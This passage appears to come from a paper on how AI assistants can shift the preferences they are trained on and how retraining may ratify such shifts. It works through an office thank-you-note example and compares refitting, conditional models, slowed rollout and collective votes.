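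They acknowledge that the limits and the baseline still have to be chosen. The baseline for an AI tutor, for example, might be a human tutor. They also concede that non-intervention is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A developer using their method would still have to make a normative choice, but would at least have to write it down.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, instead of preferences. Everyone with a stake would negotiate those standards. A developer would then only have to decide whether a good assistant may show people conspiracy theories to win their later approval, not which version of Bob counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad research agenda without decisive arguments for any one claim.

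A difficulty with this proposal is that wide use of AI can change the standards too. After a few years of AI assistants sending emails automatically, people may no longer think that a good assistant should ask first. If they then negotiated the standards again, they might simply approve what had already happened.

### How refitting can ratify a change nobody chose

Routine refitting carries the same risk, usually without any negotiation. Suppose everyone in an office has the thank-you note scores from the earlier example and writes by hand. During a busy month, the company sets its email assistant to send thank-you notes by default, and it writes 65 percent of them. Workers now expect only 35 percent of their colleagues to write by hand, just below the 37.5 percent needed to make handwriting worthwhile. Those still writing by hand switch to the assistant, and soon nobody writes by hand.

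At the next scheduled refit, the developer collects new comparisons, and everyone picks the chatbot's note. The new model predicts their choices perfectly and is performatively stable, so every later refit gives the same result. Each worker has gone from 5 to 4. No one ever preferred the office where everyone uses a chatbot, and the developer never meant to end the custom. The refit turned the result of a temporary setting into the assistant's permanent goal, though it did not cause the change.

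The proposals would detect this at different points. A weighted average would favour handwriting whatever the weights, because workers value the office with handwritten notes more both before and after. Kanwal and Tran's budget would show a large gap between this office and one without the default. Under negotiated standards, the company would have needed an agreement about automatic notes before the busy month began.

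Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo a preference the AI has locked in, because people may express it again. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding each time whether the retrained model should replace the old one. To decide, the developer would find the choices on which the old and new models differ most and ask people about the arrangements behind those choices. For thank-you notes, the developer would ask staff whether they would rather everyone wrote by hand. The developer should also keep the old model and its data, since they may be the only record of what people chose before.

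### Five possible responses

Keeping the old model makes sense when the change looks temporary or comes from careless answers. For example, a developer who refitted the model right after the *Riley* ruling would have followed a change in expectations that did not last. Developers can also keep the old model for preferences that the AI gives people no reason to revise, such as the preference for code that runs. In other cases, keeping it means serving preferences that people no longer hold, such as those of employers in 2022, who had reason to trust tailored letters.

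Refitting works for changes that had nothing to do with the AI, and for changes where B wins under both sets of preferences. If people in offices without the assistant have also come to prefer casual emails, the model should probably be refitted to match. Refitting fails when it only approves a change after the fact, as with the thank-you notes. It can also fail when people react strongly to each new model, because the predictions may then swing back and forth.

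A developer can instead train the model to learn a separate score gap for each state of society $s$. The parents' answers about Claude Pro at four levels of peer use are suitable data. This works when only people's conditional preferences have changed, but the model becomes unreliable if their fundamental preferences have changed too, or outside the conditions the developer has observed.

Comparisons made within each condition also cannot show which condition is better for people, because adding 5 to every score at 80 percent peer use would not change any choice that a Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the developer trains an AI to maximise those scores and the AI can affect $s$, the AI may push society towards whichever conditions happened to get high scores in the fitting. The developer should hold $s$ fixed during training and decide separately which conditions to aim for.

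Slowing or reversing the rollout is the natural response when A wins under both, or when the developer cannot yet tell and the change would be hard to undo. But a pause at half adoption would leave people in the worst position. If half the workers in an office write notes by hand and half use the chatbot, handwriting is worth 3 and the chatbot 2, for an average of 2.5, which is worse than if everyone used either method. For customs like this, the developer should therefore add whole offices one at a time.

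Reversal can fail because people may not go back on their own, as with the late-arriving parents in Haifa. In an office where everyone uses the chatbot, if only one worker returns to handwriting, that worker's payoff drops from 4 to 1. More than 37.5 percent of colleagues would have to return together before the rest had a reason to follow, so the company would need to turn off the default and also organise the switch back.

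Some questions are better decided collectively, especially when people would come to prefer whichever arrangement they lived under, or when they want one thing for themselves and another for everyone. Even with a more accurate model of people's preferences, the developer would not know which arrangement to choose in these cases. Stockholm's residents voted on the congestion charge after living both with and without it. A company could do something similar by leaving some offices without the AI until everyone has voted. People affected by the system should have a vote even if they don't use it.

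Votes have their own problems. Von Weizsäcker expects majorities to favour whatever already exists, which would protect A before a release and B after it. A majority can also override a minority that loses under either set of preferences, and many people may ignore a rule they voted for. The wording of the question also affects the result, as it did in the questions about TikTok and Instagram. Before release, the company should therefore agree on the question, who will vote and when, with the vote early enough that people can still go back to A.
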